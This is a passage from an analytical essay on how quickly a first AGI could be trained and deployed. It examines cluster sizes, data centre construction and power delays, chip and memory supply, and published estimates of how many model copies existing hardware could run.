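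His evidence about the smaller machine is circumstantial. The two models came out close together, Microsoft never mentioned a second giant cluster, and OpenAI didn't describe the reasoning model as especially hard to train.

There is a technical reason to think he could be right. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the work goes into generating the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do anywhere, even with weights two to five steps out of date. When Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

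Lockwood also has data on a couple of dozen commercial training runs, which suggest to him that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days rather than huge ones for months. Large clusters are still convenient for this, because a job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000, provided the batch can grow tenfold without passing the critical size. A developer also finds out sooner if a run has failed, and engineers don't have to watch over it day and night for months.

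Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives some support to his view. Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies had been using much of their computing power for experiments to find better training methods.

Companies still build giant single sites, which Lockwood attributes mostly to sunk cost. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4 had just made size look like the way to make progress, and such a site takes years to finish.

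Sunk cost is a plausible reason to finish a building but a weaker reason to fill it with new GPUs. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the racks cost much more than the data centres, and a company that no longer needed the racks could cancel or delay part of the order. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the Wisconsin site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs per month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the site could do about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in three months, close to the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to start falling. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest site as of November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

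A company may build a large site without needing all of it for any one model, because the same GPUs can run thousands of experiments, generate attempts for reinforcement learning or serve customers. Lockwood makes a good case that a company can build a leading model without using the world's largest cluster for a single run. He has not shown that companies need less computing in total, and a company may well choose to keep most of its computing in one place for convenience.

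### What a first AGI would need

If the first AGI is a successor to today's language models, its training will probably take at least 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Doing that in 100 days requires the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s, and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP requires 3.9 million. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents and that the world had 15.7 million. The argument for slow deployment is therefore right that a first AGI will probably need a huge number of chips, provided this means chips for training.

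The chips holding each copy of the model would need fast links to one another. The copies could be in different buildings or states, with much less bandwidth between them than inside a rack.

Running the finished model takes far fewer GPUs than training it. The hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights would take 3.7 million GPUs to train, but at 4 bits per weight it would fit on 125 B300s, fewer than two racks contain. Most of the training GPUs are there to process 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days by working on many copies of the model at once, and nobody using the model needs it to process that much text so quickly.

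A more brain-like AGI could need much less computing to train. Byrnes compares this to raising a competent engineer, which takes about 20 years of one brain's computing. Doing that computing in three months would take 80 times the hardware that runs one such mind at human speed, provided the AGI can learn 80 times faster than a person.

If an AGI never stopped learning, its copies would have to keep sharing updates too. Covenant-72B's copies did this every 20 minutes over ordinary internet connections, so an AGI's copies might not need to share a site either. The number of copies could be a harder problem, because DiLoCo already loses some learning with eight, and a company deploying an AGI widely might want to combine the experience of thousands.

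## How long it takes to build and wire a cluster

Estimates of how long a cluster takes to build run from four months to more than four years, mainly because people start counting at different points. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster in 122 days, but it started with an existing, empty factory. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) finds that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. The developer has to get permits and power, put up a building, cool it, install and connect the racks, and find the faults. Many of these jobs overlap, so the total time depends mostly on the slowest, which is usually getting power.

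The industry measures data centres by the power they draw. One gigawatt (GW) would supply around a million US homes. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), each of the site's eight buildings holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The full site would have 400,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 5,600 racks of 72.

### Land, permits and power

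Developers usually work on land, permits and power at the same time, because a site is worth little without all three. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who track construction for SemiAnalysis, start to take a project seriously once it has at least two. The biggest companies buy far more land than they expect to use and quietly drop the sites that run into trouble.

To connect a large site to the grid, a utility has to study the load, plan upgrades, order equipment, build lines and substations, and get its own approvals. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports from industry figures that the average wait in the United States has reached four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years. Slow equipment deliveries cause part of the delay. Most manufacturers need two to four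 years to deliver a large transformer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues mention one small transformer component with a wait of three to five years.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 GW of new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 311 GW of that will never become data centres. Applications slowed after Texas began to require a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the applicant controls the site.

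Many developers now avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven sites in Stargate, OpenAI's building programme with Oracle and SoftBank, will burn natural gas on site. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research company Sightline Climate, finds that sites that generate some of their own power make up less than a tenth of large projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

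On-site power can also be delayed, as Oracle found at Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico. The plan called for two gas plants, each emitting just less than the threshold for stricter regulation, but state officials doubted that the plants could stay below it. In April 2026 Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but those also need gas, and the state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power there until 2029. By October, according to The Week's *Data centers*, regulators had blocked the pipeline and Oracle had given formal notice that events outside its control might delay or cancel the project.

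Builders had started on the foundations at Project Jupiter months earlier. A developer that expects power in two years has to start building before the power arrives, so it risks having a finished building with no electricity.

### The building, cooling and racks

The shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, according to Lovely. Wang gives 12 to 18 months as the typical time for a large site. Experienced developers order transformers and switchgear well before the walls go up. Some also buy prefabricated sections, which need fewer electricians on site.

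Prefabrication speeds up a building's shell more than the equipment inside it. DataOne, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries added two months, and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. Satellite images from mid-December 2025 showed that half the building still lacked working chillers, the machines that cool the water. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

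Epoch AI, which tracks large sites with satellite images and permits, assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. That covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. It pushes the date back if the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then. The 150 days is a general assumption that doesn't account for the fastest builders, such as xAI, which finished the whole of Colossus in less time.

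### Cables, switches and faults

*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the most detailed public description of the wiring. One of its designs has 98,304 GPUs in four groups of 24,576. Every GPU needs its own link to a switch. In Nvidia's recommended layout, the eight GPUs in a server connect to eight different switches up to 50 metres away. At that distance the links have to be optical, so one end of the links alone needs 98,304 transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light. Technicians spend a long time running the cables. A simpler layout puts the switches in the same rack as the GPUs and uses short copper cables, which the manufacturer can test before delivery.

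The links from GPUs to switches are only the bottom layer of the network. Each group in this design has three layers of switches with full bandwidth between them, so every layer needs as many links as there are GPUs:

3 × 98,304 ≈ 295,000 links

With 64-port switches, a common size for that generation, the lower two layers each need one switch per 32 GPUs and the top layer needs one per 64. That comes to 7,680 switches, not counting those that join the four groups.

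A company needs most of this network for training. A site that only ran replicas could leave out much of the long-distance wiring if each replica fit in a rack or a small group of racks.

Once the cluster is connected, technicians have to find the parts that don't work, and other parts keep failing. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each link between a GPU and its switch fails once in five years, a cluster with 100,000 links will have its first failure after about 26 minutes. Ordinary training stops when a link fails. If the software saves its progress every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, one failure can waste up to 229 GPU-days of work. Most leading companies cut the loss to about four GPU-days by keeping spare servers running and copying the lost data from other GPUs over the network. A technician may need hours or days to repair the broken server.

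Meta's experience training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 is consistent with this estimate. The company counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. But Meta's software recovered from nearly all of the interruptions without much human help, and the cluster spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

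Failures matter less when a cluster runs a finished model. A broken GPU may stop its copy of the model, but the other copies keep running. An operator can therefore start serving customers from the racks that work while technicians fix the rest.

### Colossus, Abilene and the record sites

xAI heard that Colossus would take 24 months to build, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. The company got 100,000 H100s running in 122 days and says it then doubled the number in 92. The full build took 276 days, from May 2024 to February 2025, about two months more than those two figures add up to.

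xAI saved time by skipping the two slowest stages. It converted an existing factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to put up a shell. The local grid couldn't supply enough power, so it brought in mobile generators, as Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes. The build shows how fast a company can install GPUs when it already has a building and can generate its own power. It says much less about how long a new gigawatt site takes.

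Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) is a better guide. It gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW, though some of the completion dates were still forecasts. The 1-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2, the company's next site.

Colossus 2 took longer than that. Work began around February 2025, and in June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the start of July, after about 16 months.

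Abilene is closer to an ordinary build. Construction began in the second quarter of 2024, and the first two buildings were probably running by late September 2025, about a year and a half later. Half the site was running by spring 2026. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW in July 2026. By June 2026, it expected the whole site to be finished in November, about two and a half years after construction began.

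Large sites open one building at a time, so capacity arrives in steps. Epoch AI's estimates for five of the largest show how quickly those steps can follow one another:

| Site | H100-equivalents, autumn 2025 | By end of May 2026 | Next step forecast in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | 300,000 | 690,000 | 820,000 in June 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | 92,000 | 760,000 | 840,000 in August 2026 |
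| Colossus 2 | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1.1 million in July 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 130,000 | 510,000 | 1.0 million in November 2026 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 370,000 | 740,000 in June 2026 |

Together, the five sites grew from about 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million in roughly eight months. The dates are approximate. Epoch AI's April report put Abilene at 500,000 in March, but its June figures don't show that many until late May. For record-holding sites, Epoch expects the true date to be within three months of its estimate 80 percent of the time.

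Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold per year. That rate comes from only ten data points, several of them from the same sites, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold per year. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per watt has grown roughly 1.4-fold per year as newer chips replace older ones. An owner who can't get more power can still add some computing capacity by replacing old GPUs, if the building can cool the new ones.

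Colossus 2 now has the most computing power of any site, and Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It then forecasts 2 million H100-equivalents at a Google site called Goodnight in October 2027, and more than 3.5 million at each of two other sites by January 2028. This pause would matter if a first AGI had to run on the largest single cluster, but much less if it fit on a few racks, because the other sites keep growing.

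### How lead time grows with the size of the order

The lead time also depends on how much capacity a company wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated it for orders of different sizes:

| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
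| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory from scratch | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI summarises this as about one more year of lead time for every tenfold increase in computing. The table fits that rule fairly well, since lead time rises by four or five years as investment rises 10,000-fold, from $30 million to $300 billion. But the rule is rough, and in the same article Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months.

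Epoch AI used these figures to argue that growth in computing will slow down. At the rate OpenAI was expanding, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. This is partly because investors prefer to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one, and they have to wait longer when each expansion takes longer. That reason would be weaker after a company had built an AGI, since investors would know the technology worked.

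The table shows that how long a company would wait for GPUs to deploy a first AGI depends heavily on where they come from. It could rent more capacity almost immediately if anyone had some to spare. A new gigawatt site would take two or three years. Increasing the world's supply of chips several times over would require new factories and take about five years.

New capacity keeps arriving despite long lead times, because companies order more long before they finish the previous batch. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), a count based on satellite images, found 58 GW of data centres under construction in the United States in November 2026, against 65 GW in operation. Not all of these are for AI. But if builders finish them within two years or so, US capacity will nearly double even if nobody starts another building. If the first AGI arrived during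 that period, new clusters ordered before it existed would be opening every month.

### Delays in 2026

In February 2026, Wang forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centre capacity due that year would be delayed past December. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW at about 140 sites, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, even though a typical build takes at least a year. In 2025, 26 percent of the expected capacity was delayed.

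News reports soon changed the forecast's meaning. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applied it to the United States and wrote of projects "delayed or canceled", but Wang's figure was global and consisted almost entirely of delays. Latitude Media (2026) reported that Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject even the original estimate. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, not counting what other developers were building for them. They believe Sightline tracks mainly large public announcements, many of them from newcomers who lacked financing, equipment or a grid connection and whose 2026 dates were never realistic. In the previous six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1 percent for sites that the big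 cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they rent.

Both firms sell forecasts, so neither is a neutral judge of the other's. Cleanview's count, also a commercial product, supports Knuhtsen and colleagues on how much was under construction. Wang's forecast is less dramatic than the headlines suggest. If half of the 16 GW opened on time, that 8 GW would still exceed the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025, which was a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

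Forecasts for later years discount the announcements just as heavily. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that US developers will complete 121 GW of the 300 GW they have announced for 2027 to 2030, or 40 percent. Bernstein analysts consider only 35 percent of the US pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to open. These percentages reflect how freely companies announce projects more than how slowly they build, since adding 121 GW in four years would nearly triple the amount operating today.

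The delays have several causes, and a single project often suffers from more than one:

- **Power and equipment.** Grid connections, transformers and gas turbines all have long queues. Expanding a factory that makes such equipment takes two or three years.
- **Labour.** Skilled workers are scarce, and some companies pay for housing at remote sites to attract them.
- **Local opposition.** Financial Times research found that more than 1,000 US communities tried to ban or restrict AI data centres in 2026. In Melbourne, opposition halted work on the local grid and pushed one site's next power increase to 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Australian AI data centre operator NextDC shares shed 44% on revenue delay*.
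- **Inexperience.** Newer developers tend to slip most, and first-time developers account for almost half of the US pipeline.
- **Money.** SB Energy, which is building a Stargate site in Texas, has never completed a data centre and needs $174 billion to meet its contracts.

Slow construction delays more capacity than bans on new permits do, though the bans get the most attention. Rystad Energy estimates that a new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. Slow construction already pushes nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year.

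An AGI would change how much each of these causes of delay matters. A company that owned one could probably raise as much money as it wanted and outbid others for workers, transformers and sites that already have power. That would get its own cluster finished sooner, but increasing the total number of clusters would require manufacturing more transformers, turbines and chips.

### Chips and memory

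A finished GPU needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which mounts them side by side on a common base with thousands of fine connections. Different factories handle each of these, with TSMC in Taiwan making most of the processors and a handful of companies making the memory. The number of finished GPUs is limited by whichever is scarcest, the processors, the memory or the packaging capacity.

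HBM supply is especially strained because newer GPUs use more and larger stacks of it. Memory makers have shifted production from PCs and phones to AI, which is one reason those devices now cost more. But they can shift only a limited amount of equipment and cleanroom space before they have to expand.

Epoch AI estimates that expanding a processor factory takes about two years. The most important machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. The chipmaker then installs them and adjusts the process until enough of the chips work. A new factory takes four to five years, including about three for construction and more for permits and adjustment. A memory factory uses much of the same kind of equipment, so it is unlikely to be much quicker. Packaging is less demanding, and companies can probably expand it sooner.

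Chips and buildings can each be the tighter limit at different times. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg warned in 2026, in a column quoted by The Week, that AI companies might end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. If so, the quickest way to run more copies of an AGI would be to finish the buildings. But a company that wanted ten times the world's existing capacity would run out of chips first, however fast it built data centres.

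### Why new racks take time to spread

A new type of rack takes a long time to become common. Nvidia announced its 72-GPU Blackwell racks in March 2024. Abilene, one of the first very large sites to use them, had two buildings running 18 months later and four after about two years.

Manufacturing causes part of the delay. Factories can't make every rack at once, so production of one generation may continue for a year or two, and each rack also needs new switches, cables, power supplies and cooling parts. Buildings can cause delays too. Racks that pack more GPUs together produce more heat and usually need liquid cooling, so a developer may have to change a hall designed for the previous generation. Core Scientific, a former cryptocurrency miner, blamed the delay at its site in Denton, Texas, partly on late changes to Nvidia's GB200 racks and partly on permits, weather and construction problems.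 It had promised its customer CoreWeave 250 megawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Denton had the equivalent of only 40,000 H100s by then, and 130,000 two months later.

If a first AGI needed a larger group of closely linked chips than most existing racks provide, the slow rollout of new racks could slow its deployment. If the rollout followed Blackwell's schedule, a rack launched in 2027 would not be common until late 2028 or 2029. Until then, the AGI's owner might have plenty of GPUs but few suitable racks, and would have to run the system more slowly or at higher cost on the other racks.

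However, the first few sites with a new rack can hold many GPUs. Abilene's first two Blackwell buildings had room for 100,000, or nearly 1,400 racks, at a time when most of the world's AI chips were older. AI companies also know years in advance which racks they will have in large numbers. A developer that expects to sell a model to millions of people has a strong reason to design it to run well on those racks, because a model that runs well only on the newest ones can serve few customers.

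## Running many copies on chips that already exist

By the time a developer finishes training a large model, it has assembled far more hardware than one copy needs. This is the strongest reply to the argument for slow deployment, because the developer can use the training cluster to run the result. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a LessWrong writer called devrandom works out how many copies that would be for Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. With the finished model, one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second, and devrandom allotted 30 of those to each instance:

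24,000 × 2,000 / 30 = 1,600,000 instances

The text of the post specified 40 tokens per second. A reader noticed that the calculation used a different figure, and a later version uses 40 throughout, which gives 1.2 million copies. Devrandom assumes the ratio will be similar for an AGI, so about a million AGIs could start work on the day training ended.

### What the calculation assumes

The 24,000 GPUs are an entire cluster used only to generate text. Meta had two clusters of that size when devrandom wrote, but it was still training a model with about 400 billion weights.

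Generating the 2,000 tokens per second takes 28 percent of an H100's peak arithmetic throughput, about as much as a good training run achieves. Each GPU would have to run 50 instances at once, at 40 tokens per second each. At one byte per weight, the model fills 70 of the GPU's 80 GB, which leaves 0.2 GB for each instance's KV cache. At the cache size per token that Davies and colleagues give for the larger Llama 405B, 0.2 GB holds about 800 tokens of text. Storing the weights in four bits each would raise that to about 3,700. The 1.2 million instances would therefore have enough memory for short conversations, but not to work as agents halfway through a long project.

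By the usual estimates, forty tokens per second is four or five times as fast as a person thinks. Devrandom could have counted each instance as several human-speed workers, but only if a token from the model is as useful as a token of human thought.

Llama 3 70B is also a favourable example. It learned from 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 24,000 H100s could do that in about ten days. The developer of a first AGI would more likely keep its cluster busy for months. A more general version of the calculation allows for this:

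*N* = 3 × *D* × *e* / (*T* × *s*)

Here *N* is the number of instances, *D* is the number of training tokens, *T* is the length of training in seconds and *s* is the speed of each instance in tokens per second. The ratio *e* is the chips' efficiency when running the model divided by their efficiency in training. The factor of 3 is there because training takes six operations per weight for each token, while generating a token takes two.

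The formula doesn't include the model's size. A model 100 times as large takes 100 times as much arithmetic to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes a cluster 100 times as large. So even if a first AGI were enormous, its developer would still have the arithmetic capacity to run just as many copies. Larger models are usually trained on more text too, which increases the number of copies.

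Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. By this formula, its GPUs could run 17 million instances, each generating 40 tokens per second, if they worked as efficiently as in training, or about 3.5 million at a fifth of that efficiency.

Devrandom mentions two ways the number could be much smaller. A group of weaker models might reach AGI together, at a higher cost per AGI, or a new method might need a smaller training cluster. In the second case, if AGI turned out to be brain-like, three months of training would take only about 80 times the hardware that runs one mind, so the cluster could run about 80 workers. Any others would have to run on chips the developer had for other purposes or could rent.

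Several readers doubted devrandom's expectation that a million copies of one model would add up to a superintelligence. One pointed out that identical copies have the same blind spots, and another noted that the world already has eight billion human minds. Even working separately, though, a million AGIs would be a very large deployment.

### Other estimates

Karnofsky uses the same reasoning to estimate that the computing used to train the system would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Byrnes compares this ratio with his own.

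*Counting AGIs* (2024) collects three other estimates. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the computing speed used to train GPT-4 by the number of operations GPT-4 performs per token. He got 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, assuming each model would be trained on ten times as much data as the one before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that the cost per token would stay flat as models improved, and estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected clusters in about 2027 to run "millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed.

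The post also has several estimates of its own. One assumes a fixed ratio between the computation for training and the computation per token. GPT-3's ratio gives between 7,800 and 90,000 AGIs, and GPT-4's rumoured design gives between 52,000 and 5.9 million. The GPT-3 figures are low because that model was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. The rest of the spread comes mostly from disagreement about how many tokens per second equal one person, with values in the post ranging from 1.2 to 13.

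Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, bases its estimate on hardware in use rather than on a training run. It estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models and generated about 19 trillion tokens per day. A person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

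Dividing the same computing power by Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a brain gives about 100,000 workers. Language models may need much less arithmetic than a brain for the tasks they can do, or the brain estimate may be too high.

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates from prices that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again for tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's median works out to about 0.2 H100-hours, which is fairly close.

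AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is much more aggressive. It expects a leading company to be running about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 percent of its computing power. This forecast depends on large gains in software efficiency during the year. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) expects the number of digital employees to be lower than most people would guess, because each would work all week, whereas chatbots spend most of their time waiting for the next instruction.

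### Cannell's objection

In the discussion of devrandom's post, Cannell objected that the calculation counts arithmetic, but memory for the instances' KV caches is scarcer. He thought an AGI would probably have about 100 trillion parameters, like a brain. If each instance's cache were only 1 percent as large as the weights, a million instances would need on the order of 10 million GPUs.

The arithmetic is right. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 100 TB and each cache takes 1 TB. A million caches would fill 12.5 million H100s or 3.5 million B300s.

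Devrandom replied that if AGI needed more GPUs to run, it would also need more to train, so the ratio between the two should stay the same. Cannell answered that this doesn't hold for transformers, the design behind current language models. In training, as in prefill, a GPU can process thousands of tokens of one text together. During decoding, it is fully used only when it serves many instances at once, up to a thousand, each with its own cache.

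Another commenter cited prices as evidence that the problem was small. OpenAI charged three times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and Anthropic five times as much, which suggested that generating output was only 3 to 10 times less efficient than processing input. Cannell replied that those prices were averages over many short requests. He calculated that if every request filled the model's context and the caches took up a tenth of the memory, generating output could use at most 1 percent of a GPU's arithmetic capacity.

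Long contexts matter because a worker has to learn the job. Cannell put human thought at about 9 tokens per second, or roughly a million tokens in a working week. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model when he wrote, could hold 128,000 tokens in its context, or about four hours of thought. Filling that context cost $1.25 per request, while generating a few minutes' worth of work cost 3 cents. An agent that reread its growing history at every step would therefore cost more per step as the job went on.

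Cannell's guess of 1 percent still looks reasonable for some models. Qwen3.8's cache for a million tokens is 48 GB, or 2 percent of its weights at one byte each. A million instances, each with a full working week (about a million tokens) in its cache, would need about 167,000 B300s to hold the caches. At the 890 bytes per token that DeepSeek reports, the part of a million such caches that grows with each token would fit on about 3,100. Cannell imagined a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as Qwen3.8. Its caches would be larger, though not necessarily in proportion.

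Operators can also move caches off the GPUs, as DeepSeek does. SemiAnalysis considers this necessary for long conversations, though it helps less while an agent is writing. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, agents reuse nearly all of their earlier text from one step to the next. If the operator keeps the cache, the model doesn't have to process that text again, which removes most of the repeated cost in Cannell's GPT-4 Turbo example. Instances that start from the same instructions or documents can also share one copy of that part of the cache.

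Lessons that every instance needs could go into the shared weights instead. Devrandom suggested retraining the model slightly, perhaps once an hour, and copying the change to every instance. One commenter imagined millions of instances each sending back a few kilobytes about anything new or difficult. A few thousand GPUs would train the model on this material and send out updates of a few megabytes. Another commenter was sceptical, because training a model on one task often makes it slightly worse at others. Details that matter to only one job would still have to stay in that instance's cache or notes.

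Even if none of these methods helped, the training cluster could still hold many copies. Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses 3.7 million GPUs to produce a model with 72 trillion weights, close to the size Cannell had in mind. If each GPU had 288 GB of memory, as a B300 does, the cluster would have room for about a million caches of 1 TB. That is far below the 17 million instances that the arithmetic allows, so Cannell is right that memory would be the limit. But in this case his objection doesn't undermine devrandom's conclusion of about a million AGIs.

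A smaller cluster with older chips would do worse. The 390,000 H100s that could do 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days have room for only about 31,000 caches of 1 TB. But a developer with that cluster would probably train a much smaller model, with smaller caches.

### When a copy costs too much

A working system can still be too expensive for most uses. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 forum post, bases its estimate on the 6 cents OpenAI then charged for GPT-3 to write 750 words. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters might cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. The post also assumes that a transformation would take billions of copies, which would require many new supercomputers.

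It says that GPT-3 needs hundreds of GPUs just to hold its weights, but five GPUs with 80 GB each are enough, because 175 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 350 GB.

GPT-3's price was also a poor guide to what it cost to run. A commenter calculated that generating 250 words per minute should cost about half a cent per hour in rented hardware at full efficiency, while OpenAI charged $1.20. The post's writer agreed that the hardware figure was probably more realistic. The commenter conceded that if a human-level model had appeared at that time, a hardware shortage would have slowed its deployment for a while.

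A similar calculation is possible for 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it averaged about a million, it paid a little under $2 per H100-hour. At $2, the estimates above imply these costs:

| Estimate | H100s per active worker | Cost per hour of work | Workers per million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
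| devrandom, short texts | 0.02 | $0.04 | 50 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 0.03 | $0.07 | 30 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 0.2 | $0.40 | 5 million |
| Milkweed | 0.5 | $1 | 2 million |
| Cannell, 1 TB of cache | 12.5 | $25 | 80,000 |
| 72 GPUs serving one worker | 72 | $144 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 GPUs serving one worker | 1,000 | $2,000 | 1,000 |

A software engineer costs $50 to $100 per hour, so an AGI that did the same work at the same speed would be cheaper if it used fewer than 25 to 50 H100s. Even Cannell's agents, which need a lot of memory, would be cheaper than an engineer. An AGI that needed 1,000 GPUs to do one worker's job would be worth running only for exceptionally valuable work, such as designing a cheaper successor.

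These costs would rise if an AGI worker on half an H100 could earn $50 per hour, because companies would bid up GPU rents until most of that money went to the chips' owners. An AGI could then be expensive to hire even if it were cheap to run, because there would not be enough chips to meet demand.

### Models that think for longer

Reasoning models improve their answers by first writing out a long chain of thought. This takes more computing per answer, so the same chips could do the work of far fewer people. *Counting AGIs* considers a model that needs 1,000 tokens to achieve what a person does with one. At that rate, the 1.2 million instances on devrandom's cluster would do the work of only about 6,000 people.

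GPT-5's token use suggests a smaller penalty. It used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinks the equivalent of roughly 30,000 tokens in that time, so GPT-5 used about 3 to 30 times as many. At that rate, devrandom's cluster could do the work of about 170,000 to 1.7 million people.

The first AGI might be worse than GPT-5 in this respect. A developer can get more ability by training a larger model or by letting an existing one think for longer. If a developer in a hurry chooses longer thinking, the first AGI may need an enormous amount of it to do the hardest tasks. One reader of devrandom's post raised this possibility after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and concluded that the overhang would be much smaller. Longer thinking also fills the KV cache, which makes Cannell's problem worse.

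But the penalty would be smaller for easier work. An efficient system should answer easy questions immediately, so the same GPUs could run many copies on routine jobs or a few on the hardest ones. The developer might be able to run only a few thousand copies that match top scientists, but millions that can do ordinary office work.

### Shortages since 2025

OpenAI had too few chips to offer GPT-4.5, a very large model, to all its paying users at launch. When the model came out in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of GPUs, and at first only subscribers to its $200-a-month plan could use it. OpenAI said it would add tens of thousands of GPUs, and about a week later it began extending access to its $20 subscribers. But that August, it began offering GPT-5 to free users on the day of release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300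 billion parameters per token, which would make it cheap enough to serve at that scale.

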